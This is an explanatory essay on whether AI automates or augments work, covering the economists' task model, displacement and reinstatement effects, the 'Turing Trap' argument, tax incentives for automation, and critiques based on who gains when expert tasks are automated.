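# Automation versus augmentation: whether AI replaces workers or complements them

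## The task model behind the distinction

Automation is technology that lets machines or software do tasks that workers did before. Augmentation is technology that makes workers more capable at existing or new tasks. Labor economists use the distinction to explain why some inventions have wiped out livelihoods while others have raised pay, and the spread of generative AI has brought both terms into policy debate. Some economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, want companies and governments to steer AI toward augmentation. Others doubt that anyone can use the distinction to predict who will gain and who will lose. Much of the argument on both sides draws on a theory called the task model.

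### From jobs to tasks

A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call tasks the building blocks of work and concede that they can be defined broadly or narrowly. The unit matters because a new machine usually does only one part of a nurse's or an electrician's job, and the question is what happens to demand for the other tasks.

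A machine is a substitute for a worker if cheaper machines lower demand for that worker's labor, and a complement if they raise it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of substitution, and autopilot systems and pilots as an example of complementarity. The same machine can substitute for one worker and complement another.

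The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. For a single industry, economists measure it against value added, which is roughly sales minus purchases from other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labor share fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016 in US manufacturing, and from 58% to 52% in US national income.

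Until the early 2000s, most economists studying computers and pay grouped workers by education. They found that firms that bought computers also hired more college graduates, and called this skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that this phrase only labels the correlation. They asked what computers do and classified tasks accordingly. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It is nonroutine if people can do it but nobody can write down the rules. They hypothesized that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. For example, better bibliographic searches improve a lawyer's research.

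They put this in a short production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β is a number between zero and one. Routine labor and computers are added together, so either can replace the other, and a fall in the price of computers lowers pay for routine work. Nonroutine labor multiplies that sum, so each additional hour of nonroutine work produces more when a firm has more routine input.

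To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government reference work on what each occupation requires, with samples of US workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and nonroutine cognitive work grew. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and they were small and insignificant in the 1960s, before computers spread. The model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations, which researchers would have missed by studying job titles alone.

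"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) classed driving through city traffic as nonroutine work, but driverless taxis now operate in several US metropolitan areas. Modern AI learns from examples, so it does not need a programmer to spell out the rules. The tasks classed as routine in 2003 are therefore a poor guide to what machines can do today, but one can still ask of each task whether a machine can do it.

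### Who does which task

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this approach into a general model of automation. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out its current form. Making a product requires a set of tasks. For a car, these include designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. Within one narrow task, a capable machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, since a welding robot and a human welder both produce welds. Across the economy, machines and workers are imperfect substitutes, because each is better at some tasks than at others.

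Firms then assign each task to whichever of labor or capital does it more cheaply. The cost of a task done by a worker is the wage divided by the worker's output per hour, and firms make the same calculation for the machine. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten orders an hour, so each order costs $3. Before suitable software exists, the machine's cost is in effect infinite and the clerk keeps the task. The clerk loses the task whether new software processes an order for $2.90 or for 10 cents, but the firm saves 29 times as much per order at the lower price.

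Automation of this kind affects the demand for labor in two ways. Demand falls when a task passes from workers to machines, which is called the displacement effect. Demand for labor in the remaining tasks rises when automation cuts costs and output grows, which is called the productivity effect. Both effects occurred in the cotton industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheaper, so the industry needed more weavers. Mechanized weaving followed, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount.

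The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labor when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) consider it a more powerful counterweight to automation than cost savings, because cost savings alone do not return tasks to workers.

### Ten tasks

The three effects meet in an identity:

wage bill = output × labor share

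The wage bill is everything employers pay workers. In an economy with ten tasks that each receive a tenth of all spending, the labor share is 70% if people do seven of the tasks and machines do three. If output is 100, the wage bill is 70.

Now a machine takes over one of the seven tasks. The labor share drops to 60%, which is the displacement effect. For workers as a group to earn the same total of 70 as before, the productivity effect must raise output by about 17%, to about 117 (70 divided by 0.6).

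| Situation | Tasks done by people | Output | Labor share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 of 10 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| One task automated, output up 5% | 6 of 10 | 105 | 60% | 63 |
| One task automated, output up about 17% | 6 of 10 | 116.7 | 60% | 70 |
| One task automated, output up 20% | 6 of 10 | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| As in the 5% case, then a new human task replaces a machine-run one | 7 of 10 | 105 | 70% | 73.5 |

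If output rises 5%, the wage bill still falls 10%, while a 20% rise in output increases it by about 3%. Even then, the wage bill grows far less than output. Acemoglu and Restrepo make the more general point that automation raises output per worker more than it raises wages.

The 5% case corresponds to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. The technology is good enough to displace workers but saves little money, like the software at $2.90 an order. For a given number of displaced workers, a more productive technology is better for labor because it cuts costs more, which increases demand for the remaining human tasks more. This is contrary to the common intuition that the most capable machines are the ones to fear. According to Restrepo, savings are large when the technology is highly productive and the skills it replaces are scarce.

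In the last row of the table, a new task for people replaces one that machines did. The labor share returns to 70% and output stays at 105, so the wage bill is 5% above its starting point.

For simplicity, the example holds each task's share of spending at a tenth, but in the full model that share changes when a task becomes cheaper. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as welding and painting are in a car plant, the cheaper task takes a smaller share of total cost and the labor share recovers somewhat. If tasks are easy to substitute, the labor share falls further. Restrepo proves that displacement dominates in either case for the firms and industries that automate, though it is harder to tell whether the labor share of the whole economy rises or falls. The total wage bill can rise while the people who lost the seventh task earn less, particularly if they cannot move to other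 work.

### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

The US labor share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century and has fallen only in the last four decades. If automation were the only force at work, two centuries of it should have pushed the labor share toward zero.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how much displacement and reinstatement lay behind this record. They inferred both from industry data, counting a fall in an industry's labor share as displacement if changes in wages and capital costs could not explain it, and a corresponding rise as reinstatement. Between 1947 and 1987 the two were equal, and the wage bill per person grew by 2.5% a year, driven largely by productivity, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. In the three decades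 after 1987, Acemoglu and Restrepo found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In terms of the identity, the labor share was falling while output grew too slowly to make up for it.

A weakness of this inference is that the method may count as automation other things that lower an industry's labor share, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher markups over cost. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) partly addresses this problem by measuring automation, new tasks and markups separately. It divides US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and place of birth, and compares how their wages and hours changed from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% and its hours worked per person by 8.2%, relative to other groups. When a group gained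 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its relative hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups, and markups played a more limited role. Because comparing groups cannot show how far automation raised or lowered everybody's pay at once, the paper uses a separate structural model to estimate that.

New tasks are harder to observe than robots. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) counts them using the US Census Bureau's internal index of some 35,000 occupational titles. Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and the Bureau's coders look up each answer in the index. When a description that fits no existing title keeps turning up, managers may add a new one. Airplane designers entered the index in 1950, mental-health counselors in 1970 and wind turbine technicians in 2010. The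 paper compares successive editions, discards new titles that only reword old ones, and estimates that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

The 60% is approximate because the Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. If four in ten of an occupation's titles were new, the researchers assigned four in ten of its workers to new work. They could check this against the full 1940 census, where the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. A new title also does not always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. The usual paraphrase, that about six in ten workers hold specialties that did not exist in 1940, is therefore slightly too strong.

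Autor and colleagues also tested whether automation and augmentation have different effects by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, such as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, which matched the work of mail handlers. Patents that resembled what an occupation produces counted as augmentation, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which matched fingernail technicians. Although many occupations had plenty of both, new job titles appeared and employment grew where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents brought no new titles and reduced employment. The pattern held when the researchers used only the variation in patenting that stemmed from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were attracting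 inventors.

Reinstatement did not necessarily help the people whom automation had displaced. Between 1940 and 1980, a substantial share of new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has appeared mainly in high-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, low-paid personal and health services replaced most of the lost middle-skill work.

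### Three meanings of augmentation

In everyday use, augmentation often means doing one's existing tasks faster or better. An electrician who swaps a manual wire stripper for an electric one finishes more installations in a day. Acemoglu and colleagues call such tools labor-augmenting and consider their effect on earnings ambiguous, because higher output can lower the price of the work, and the result depends on how much more of it customers then buy. The labor share hardly changes because no task shifts between workers and machines.

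Augmentation can also mean being able to do new tasks. Ethernet networks, fiber optics and occupancy sensors gave electricians work that required expertise nobody had needed before. In the task model this is reinstatement, and it raises the labor share. Brynjolfsson's essay "The Turing Trap" (2022), which argues for augmentation, mostly uses the word in this sense. But some tasks are new only to the worker. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen, which used to require a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, possibly at the expense of the people who did the work before.

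In more recent research on chatbots, augmentation describes a style of conversation. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed over four million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They classed 57% as augmentation, meaning that the user was learning or going back and forth over a piece of work, and 43% as automation, meaning that the user handed over the request with little further involvement. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic again classed just over half of conversations on Claude's website and app as augmentation, but automation dominated among customers whose own software calls the model. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what people did with the results. They also could not tell whether someone asking a dietitian's question was a dietitian.

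Much of the disagreement about augmentation comes from mixing these meanings. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo argue against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside labor, because a tool for existing tasks can lower the wages of the workers who use it, while new tasks raise them. The conversational meaning adds to the confusion. Anthropic counts a translator who revises a draft with a chatbot over several rounds as a case of augmentation, but in the task model the chatbot has automated the first draft. Records of the conversation don't show whether agencies go on to buy more or fewer hours of the translator's time.

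## The case for steering AI toward augmentation

### The Turing Trap

The best-known argument for augmentation concerns both bargaining power and pay. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that AI researchers have pursued this kind of imitation ever since, and that it threatens people who live on wages.

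An employer who cannot produce anything without workers has to share the proceeds with them. Workers keep that bargaining power if machines let them do things that nobody could do before. If machines copy what people already do, employers can replace workers, wages fall, and more income goes to the owners of the machines. Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. A government could still tax the owners and support everyone else, but people whose work nobody needs would have no means of improving their position and would be badly placed to resist if the owners wanted to end the arrangement.

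Brynjolfsson uses the theory of incomplete contracts to link knowledge to power. A contract cannot cover every eventuality, so whoever controls an asset that production depends on has more bargaining power when something unforeseen happens. A worker's know-how is such an asset, and an employer cannot buy it outright. Even a medium-sized business needs more know-how than any one person can hold, so many people have some power over the business. Once the know-how is in software, a single company can own and copy it.

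The political step is the hardest to test. Brynjolfsson's main example is free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain. But retirees in rich democracies receive large public pensions without working, which suggests that votes can protect people who have little other bargaining power. A defender of the argument could reply that retirees are a minority and that workers' taxes pay for much of their support.

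Brynjolfsson also considers imitation the less valuable goal. Suppose that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of pottery, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value that economies have created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time. Similarly, Amazon gained far more by changing how people find and buy books than it would have saved by putting robot cashiers in bookstores.

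The Greek example depends on the machines doing only the jobs that already existed. Machines that could also do research might have discovered antibiotics.

As further evidence, Brynjolfsson points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and credits this to technology that increased what workers could do. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. But a bulldozer also does the work of many people with shovels, so in the task model it is partly automation.

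Some of the essay's claims are about what AI could not do in 2022. Brynjolfsson wrote that it was difficult or impossible for machines to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry, and that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist but could not do the job's 26 other tasks. In earlier research, he and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That research dates from 2018, before language models could write software or draft a report, so it is weak evidence of AI's limits now.

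### Why three groups lean toward automation

Technologists like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can ask for a machine that does something people already do, but it is hard even to think of a useful task that no person or machine has done.

Replacing a worker in one task is the simplest way for a business to use a new machine. The rest of the process stays the same, and the manager can measure the saving. Labor is the largest item in most companies' budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers.

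Brynjolfsson argues that policymakers have made the tax code favor automation. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none, both pay corporate tax, but only the first also pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax. Governments also do too little about training. A company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, so it spends less on training than would be best for the economy.

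This matters mostly because employers do not bear all the harm when people lose their work. Families and towns suffer too. Brynjolfsson therefore wants to remove or reverse the extra incentives to automate, without slowing the technology down. He concedes in a footnote that telling complements from substitutes can be "trickier in practice" than in theory, so he prefers broad measures, such as training and tax incentives, to rules about particular technologies.

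### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues restated the case in 2026 as a case for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is know-how that a valuable task requires and that few people have. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while controllers need years of training.

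They sort technologies into five types by their effect on this kind of scarcity. Four of their examples come from electrical work and one from medicine.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of existing or new expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
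| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A cable stripper can raise or lower electricians' revenue, depending on how far prices fall. Suppose each electrician completes four installations a day at $100 each, and better tools let all of them complete five. If customers will buy the extra work at $85 an installation, each electrician's daily revenue rises from $400 to $425. If the price has to drop to $75, revenue falls to $375. An improved version of a tool they already use can also raise or lower it.

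Besides displacing workers, automation devalues their expertise when it takes over tasks that require it. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that could write the stories. Both technologies automate part of the work, but the stories are what studios pay screenwriters for.

New tasks avoid these problems because they create demand for know-how that few people yet have, and they take no work away from anyone who already does them. However, the know-how has to be scarce. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues count these jobs as more work rather than new work, because people can learn them quickly and the pay is low.

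This makes "pro-worker" a demanding label, and a technology can fail to qualify for it while still helping most of the workers it affects. Ride-hailing apps do not qualify, although they opened taxi driving to many people who did not know the streets and had no taxi license. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the economywide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But the newcomers evidently preferred driving to their alternatives, and they far outnumber the drivers who lost out.

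### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The same paper compares three hypothetical AI tools for the 161,000 Americans who maintain aircraft and earn a median of $79,000. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells an untrained person which screw to turn. Airlines would no longer need certified technicians, so technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more people.

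The second tool, the AMT Assistant, works with a trained technician. It suggests tests, fills in paperwork and helps with rare faults that the technician could not solve alone. Technicians become more capable, but veterans may earn less because novices can now take on repairs that only veterans used to do.

AMT Liftoff is a tool that retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. Demand for this work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so the retrained technicians don't displace other workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool unequivocally pro-worker but acknowledge that such cases may be rare.

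Their real examples are less clear-cut. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has a tool that diagnoses faults and drafts maintenance reports, and it has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on the reports. There is no data on its effect on wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, where a voice chatbot lets couriers with hearing impairments communicate with customers by phone. These couriers had received worse customer ratings than other couriers, and the chatbot closed the gap. But they were doing an existing job, so the chatbot's effect is hard to distinguish from expertise-leveling.

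A tool's design may not determine how employers use it. An AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest gives advice on stains and checks that the work meets the contract. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker, but guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaning assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

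### Why companies might not build such tools

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies invest too little in pro-worker tools, even though companies should want these tools without government help if the tools make employees more productive. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist.

One argument for steering AI toward augmentation is that employers may automate to gain bargaining power. If workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a profitable product depends on them, managers can raise profits by making those workers replaceable. This can pay even when a machine is less productive than the workers, as long as shareholders' gains exceed the loss in output. Employers in conflict with a union have a similar motive.

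AI developers in turn build what their customers buy. Companies that have spent years selling automation software have the staff and sales channels for more of it, and start-ups build on the large companies' platforms or hope to be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that ideology also plays a part, because computer scientists treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their field's highest goal. They define AGI as machines that exceed all human capabilities.

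A simpler explanation is that automation may just be more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this but do not think it is the whole story, mainly because AI makes mistakes. A machine that works alone has to be right almost every time, whereas a doctor can benefit from a stethoscope that is far from infallible. This advantage of assistance over automation shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues expect that change to be slow and call AGI a distant goal, but an investor who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to fund tools that it would make obsolete.

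### The tax argument

Taxes are the one incentive in this debate that economists have measured closely. An effective tax rate is the share of a return paid in tax after deductions. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the effective US rate on labor was 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the public benefits people lose when they work. For equipment and software, they found a rate of about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

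About half of the decline up to the 2010s came from more generous depreciation rules. A company that buys a robot normally deducts the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Under bonus depreciation, it can deduct much or all of the cost at once, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo then used a task model to calculate the best tax rates, which were about 18% for labor and 27% for capital. The rate on labor is lower because hiring frictions already hold employment down. Moving from the rates of the 2010s to these would raise employment by 4% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. Welfare would rise only slightly, by the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption.

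If the government cannot reach those rates, they propose a tax on automation at the margin. At their estimate of 10.15%, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Order-processing software at 10 cents would still replace a clerk at $3, but software at $2.90 would not, and the economy would lose very little by keeping the clerk on the task. In the model, employment rises by 1.1% and output falls by 0.1%.

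Two Washington think tanks rejected the argument. ITIF, in *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), objected that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, added that the argument leaves out the productive work cashiers can do once self-checkout frees them. This second objection overlooks that displaced workers in the model do move to other tasks, but gain little because the machine was barely cheaper than they were.

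The objection about wages is more serious, since machines also make workers in the remaining tasks more productive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo accept this, and one of their reforms combines a tax on marginal automation with a slightly lower general tax on capital. The disagreement depends largely on how much saving falls when governments tax its returns. Many theoretical models assume that in the long run the supply of capital responds without limit to its after-tax return, which makes taxing it very costly. Studies of actual wealth taxes find a much weaker response, and the 2020 paper relies on those studies.

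Later law has moved further from what they recommended. The full write-off in the 2017 reform was temporary and had shrunk to 40% of the cost by 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored it permanently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the act cut the effective rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% and the rate on prepackaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These estimates come from a different model and include no rate for labor, so one cannot subtract them from the 25.5%. But the act clearly made equipment and software cheaper relative to workers than they were just before it.

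The effect on automation is less clear. The Congressional Research Service expects the change to raise business investment by only about 1.3%. Reversing it would presumably reduce investment by about as much, although the projects companies dropped might include the barely profitable automation that the 2020 paper recommends preventing.

### Changing the technology and changing the incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions, including rebalancing the tax code. Four of these would influence what developers build. Governments could use their purchasing power in health care and education, hire AI experts, fund research on how people and AI work together, and run prize competitions for useful tools. Public insurance programs pay for 43% of US health spending, which totaled $4.9 trillion in 2023. The US government has used this kind of leverage before. After Congress attached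 payments and penalties to electronic health records in 2009, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. This shows that the government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can choose one that makes workers' expertise more valuable.

The other five, which would change incentives, are the tax reform, stricter antitrust enforcement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, legal protection for the expertise that companies use to train AI, and looser occupational licensing. The last two conflict. Paying people whose work trains AI would protect the value of scarce expertise, while looser licensing would let nurse practitioners with AI tools do more of what doctors do. That would be good for patients and nurses but would make doctors' expertise less scarce.

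Most of these arguments leave open what engineers should build instead of automated workers. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan try to answer that question. They want researchers to work on "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can intervene partway through. They also want agents that respond fast enough for conversation. A person can delegate work to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, but can't really work together with them.

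Software illustrates Unger and Narayanan's argument. Programmers have published vast amounts of code along with its revision history, so AI learned to write code that programmers can read and change. If it had learned only from finished programs, it would produce software that nobody could inspect, and they think it would then replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. Law and medicine have no comparable public record of how professionals reach their results. Companies are now collecting such records, often to automate the work, and Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that the same data could serve either automation or augmentation. For example, a record of a lawyer's steps can make an agent easier to correct, but also easier to run without a lawyer.

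### Official and corporate language

AI companies use the language of both automation and augmentation. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which describes automation. Microsoft sells its AI assistants under the name Copilot, and Anthropic publishes the share of conversations it classes as augmentation. Neither the name nor the statistic commits either company to raising demand for anyone's labor.

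In the United States, administrations of both parties have endorsed augmentation. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for uses that "positively augment human work". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promised that AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it. For workers, the plan recommended training in AI skills, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and better data on how AI affects employment. These recommendations are directed at federal agencies and do not oblige companies to choose augmentation over automation.

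The budget act, which Trump had signed earlier that month, is binding, but its write-off does not distinguish between automation and augmentation. A contractor can immediately deduct the full cost of a cable-installing robot, just as it can for an electric cable stripper.

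## The case that the distinction misleads

Critics of the case for augmentation see no reason for governments to treat the robot and the cable stripper differently. They doubt that anyone can tell from what a machine does whether workers will earn more or less once employers use it.

### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that gains and losses depend less on whether a machine takes over a task than on whose task it is. If the task requires a rare skill, a machine that does it can open the job to many people who lack that skill. They call this outcome a Turing Transformation, in response to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

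Their model, which adapts one of Acemoglu's, describes an industry with two tasks:

Y = min{y₁, y₂}

Y is output, and y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task done. A unit of one task is useless without a unit of the other. Every worker has two hours. Anyone can do a unit of task 2 in an hour, but only skilled workers can do a unit of task 1 in that time. The number of skilled workers is 1, and the total number of workers is a. Anyone can earn w an hour outside the industry.

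Suppose that a = 3, so there are two generic workers for each skilled one, and that the outside wage, w, is 0.2 an hour. Before AI, firms hire only the skilled worker, who spends an hour on each of the two tasks and produces 1. Firms pay this worker between 0.4, the outside wage for two hours, and the full 1, depending on bargaining. They could give task 2 to a generic worker, but dividing the tasks between people causes a coordination loss, b, which reduces output by 35% and makes the division unprofitable.

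Now AI can do task 1 at a cost of c = 0.4 per unit. Each worker, skilled or not, spends both hours on task 2 and produces 2(1−b) = 1.3 units of output after the coordination loss. The AI costs 0.52 per worker, which leaves 0.78 each, or 2a(1−b)(1−c) = 2.34 for all three.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker's pay | 0.4 to 1 | 0.78 |
| Each generic worker's pay | 0.4, outside the industry | 0.78 |
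| Total wages in the industry | 0.4 to 1 | 2.34 |
| Total income of all three workers | 1.2 to 1.8 | 2.34 |

The generic workers nearly double their income, while a skilled worker who used to earn 1 loses 0.22. But if a = 1, there are no generic workers to benefit. Production with AI would yield 0.78, less than the 1 a skilled worker produces without it, so firms would have no reason to adopt it except to cut pay. A firm that could hire at the outside wage would make a profit of 0.38 with the AI. It could therefore refuse to pay the skilled worker more than 0.62 for working in the old way, so the AI would lower wages even if no one used it.

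The gains also depend on how much market power the seller of the AI has. If one company controlled the AI and charged 0.69 per unit instead of 0.4, generic workers would be back at about 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have that much power.

Their best-known example is the London taxi. Drivers have had to pass a test of their knowledge of the city's streets since 1865, and most study for three to four years. Navigation is task 1 and driving is task 2. Phones now navigate for free, so almost anyone with a car can do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone, though not all full-time.

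Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the effect more closely in customer support. They studied 5,172 agents who dealt with software problems in conversations that averaged over half an hour. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested what to say, and agents could ignore its suggestions. Because the company introduced it in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved most, and the best agents gained little or nothing.

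"The Turing Trap" warns against focusing on AI that imitates people, and this tool imitates what skilled agents already do. Yet it helped the least skilled agents most. The study measured only productivity, so it doesn't show whether novices' pay rose or whether the company eventually needed fewer agents.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can widen inequality. Computers and the internet did things that people could not, and mainly benefited educated workers who were already well paid. This evidence is weaker because computers also took over bookkeeping and clerical work, so automation may have widened the gap instead. They concede that it is hard to put either technology in one category.

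### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, offer a more precise rule based on whether the tasks that remain after automation require more or less expertise than the original job. Pay rises when automation removes the easy tasks, because fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, and falls when it removes the hard tasks, because more people qualify.

The historical record in *Expertise* fits this rule. When automation removed a job's inexpert tasks, as it did for accounting clerks, wages rose and employment fell. The reverse happened when it removed expert tasks, as in taxi driving. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by around 60% between 2000 and 2018 while their relative earnings fell. Automating expert tasks can therefore hurt the people who already have a job while helping those who want to enter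 it.

A simulation by Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, supports the same conclusion. They used workers' career histories to estimate a model of the US labor market in which AI can automate tasks, make everyone faster at them, or lower the skill they require. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%, almost entirely because tasks require less skill. Automation and higher speed raise average wages but hardly affect the ratio.

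These are projections based on language models' ratings of what AI can do to each task. They also depend on who uses AI. When the model includes the higher cost of adoption for less skilled workers, the gap still narrows by 15%, but the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%.

If AI lets novices do experts' work, it matters whether the novices become experts. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. They randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use an AI drafting tool and 43 to work without one. After three months, everyone drafted a patent from the same materials. Outside attorneys, who did not know which lawyers had the tool, scored the AI-assisted drafts 0.38 standard deviations higher, enough to lift a typical lawyer by more than 10 percentile points. Lawyers with less than seven years'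 experience gained more than their seniors.

Then the researchers took the tool away and asked all the lawyers to correct a flawed draft. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with AI beat other senior lawyers by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

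The result for junior lawyers is tentative. Only 24 of them completed the unaided task, including seven from the group without AI, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Google also built the tool, paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors. Still, the finding qualifies the claim that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Junior lawyers produced better drafts while they had the tool, but somebody has to check those drafts, and the people who got better at checking were already experts. If AI drafts need expert review, senior lawyers may keep more of their advantage than the skilled worker in the two-task model does.

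Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of the argument about winners and losers, and they grant that their hypothetical Automator would open aircraft maintenance to people who now earn less elsewhere. Their better reply is that the gains may not last. Ride-hailing drivers benefited because phones could navigate but not drive, and driverless taxis are now taking over the driving. In the two-task model, the industry would need no workers if AI did both tasks, whatever the value of a.

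As in the task model, labor's share of the industry's output falls. If the skilled worker used to earn the full value of output, the share drops from 100% to 60%, because the AI takes 40%. Total wages still more than double. So most workers can gain even when the labor share falls, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right that the word "automation" is not enough to establish who gains.

### How much more customers will buy

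Those gains depend on the generous assumption that customers buy all the output at the old price, even though output rises from 1 to 3.9 in the example. At that price, a skilled worker who kept working without AI would still produce 1 and have no reason to accept 0.78. The skilled worker loses only because the whole industry switches to AI at once in the model. In a real market, the loss would more likely come from the price falling as output grew.

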